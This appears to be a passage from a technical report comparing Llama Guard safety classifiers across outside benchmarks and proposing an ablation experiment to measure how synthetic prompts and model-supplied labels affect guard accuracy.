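Llama Guard 2 clearly outperforms Llama Guard 1 in every test that includes both, as Meta also found. Some of the improvement fits the change in policy well. On a specialist test that Choi and colleagues built for finance, medicine and law, F1 for medical responses rose from 0.237 to 0.712. Llama Guard 2 was the first version with a category for specialised advice, so its training labels covered hazards that the first version was not trained to flag.

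But the new policy may also have lowered scores on ToxicChat. In Choi and colleagues' results, F1 fell from 0.616 to 0.471, and Llama Guard 3-8B recovered only to 0.537. ToxicChat's labels follow a definition of offensive language on social media. Meta's first policy explicitly prohibited slurs, while the later ones don't, so the newer models could score lower on ToxicChat even when they apply their own policy correctly.

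Llama Guard 3-8B's advantage over Llama Guard 2 is much less certain. Meta reported a gain of 0.062 on English responses. Wu and colleagues found gains of 0.036 on responses and 0.038 on prompts. Choi and colleagues found a gain only on prompts, and the two models' scores in *AprielGuard* are almost the same. Kang and colleagues found a large decline overall, although Llama Guard 3-8B did better on all three kinds of social media content. They concluded that newer versions cover more risks but can do worse on common ones.

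Outside tests support Meta's claim that Llama Guard 3 raises fewer false alarms in English. In the *AprielGuard* comparison, the false positive rate fell from 0.07 to 0.05, while recall fell from 0.71 to 0.68. Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 mainly flagged too much safe content, whereas Llama Guard 3-8B mainly missed unsafe content. This is what one would expect if the harmless prompts Meta added to the training data reduced false alarms as intended. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also reports high accuracy on PHTest, which tests for false alarms, with 94.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3 and 93.2 per cent for Llama Guard 4.

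Meta's card reports an 8-point gain for Llama Guard 4, but its table covers only responses. The declines in outside tests are mostly on prompts, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3-8B on all six sets in *OpenGuardrails* and on all seven prompt sets in *AprielGuard*. On the four *AprielGuard* sets that include responses, it scored 0.02 higher on one, the same on another, and 0.01 and 0.05 lower on the other two.

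On English responses, the two models are probably about equal on tests other than Meta's own. On prompts, Llama Guard 4 seems slightly worse, which contradicts Meta's statement that it roughly matches or exceeds its predecessors at filtering inputs. An operator who filters only English text prompts has little reason to upgrade, though Llama Guard 4 is the better choice for images.

The one exception is *AprielGuard*'s test of whether guards detect attacks such as jailbreaks and planted instructions. F1 on this test rose from 0.37 for Llama Guard 2 to 0.53 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.63 for Llama Guard 4. Adversarial prompts from Llama 3's safety training could have helped. But some of the attacks in the test have harmless content, which guards don't need to flag under Meta's policy, so part of the increase may come from guards flagging unusual wording.

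Small differences in these comparisons mean little, because the test setup can affect a score more than the version of the guard does. On SafeRLHF, a set of prompts and responses, Choi and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3-8B an F1 of 0.451, while *AprielGuard* gives it 0.89. The two projects must have used different samples, labels or instructions. Inan and colleagues also showed that changing the wording of the instructions can change a score without any new training. Llama Guard 1's AUPRC on OpenAI's moderation set rose from 0.837 under its own policy to 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added.

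### The missing ablation

To measure the effect of synthetic data, Meta would need an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient and keeps the rest the same. Choi and colleagues did something close to this with their own guard. They removed one kind of data at a time from its 56,653 training examples and retrained it:

| Data removed | Examples removed | F1 on public prompts | F1 on public responses |
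|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Specialist examples written by models | 19,907 | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| Conversations from real users | 8,859 | 0.841 | 0.779 |
| Data from human-written safety sets | 27,887 | 0.813 | 0.739 |

Removing the sets with human-written prompts lowered scores on public tests the most, but those sets supplied almost half of the examples, so the guard also had much less data to learn from. Models wrote the responses and supplied the labels in those sets. The synthetic specialist data helped as intended, since removing it lowered F1 on specialist prompts from 0.933 to 0.853.

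A better experiment for Llama Guard would replace data instead of removing it. Meta could train four guards from Llama 3.1 8B with the same policy, number of examples and training settings:

| Guard | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Written by people | Written by Llama models | Supplied by people |
| B | Written by people | Written by Llama models | Supplied by Llama 3 |
| C | Written by a model | Written by Llama models | Supplied by people |
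| D | Written by a model | Written by Llama models | Supplied by Llama 3 |

A and B would have the same text, so a difference in their results would come from the labels. Comparing A with C would show the effect of model-written prompts, and D would show whether the two kinds of synthetic data do more harm or good together than separately. All four would use model-written responses because a deployed guard classifies those.

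The test set should contain prompts from real users and responses from several companies' chatbots. People who did not label the training data should label the test set under the same policy, since A and C could otherwise gain from having learned the original annotators' habits.

The test would also need about 1,700 unsafe examples to detect a 2-point difference in recall between two guards that each catch about 90 per cent of unsafe examples, treating the two results as independent (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,729). Detecting the same difference for self-harm alone would take that many self-harm examples. Meta should also train each guard several times, because random variation between training runs can produce a small gap.

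The training would be cheap for Meta, judging by the first Llama Guard's short run on a single machine. Outside researchers could run a smaller version too, since Anthropic's prompts, Meta's policy and the base models are public. Their main expense would be the human labels.
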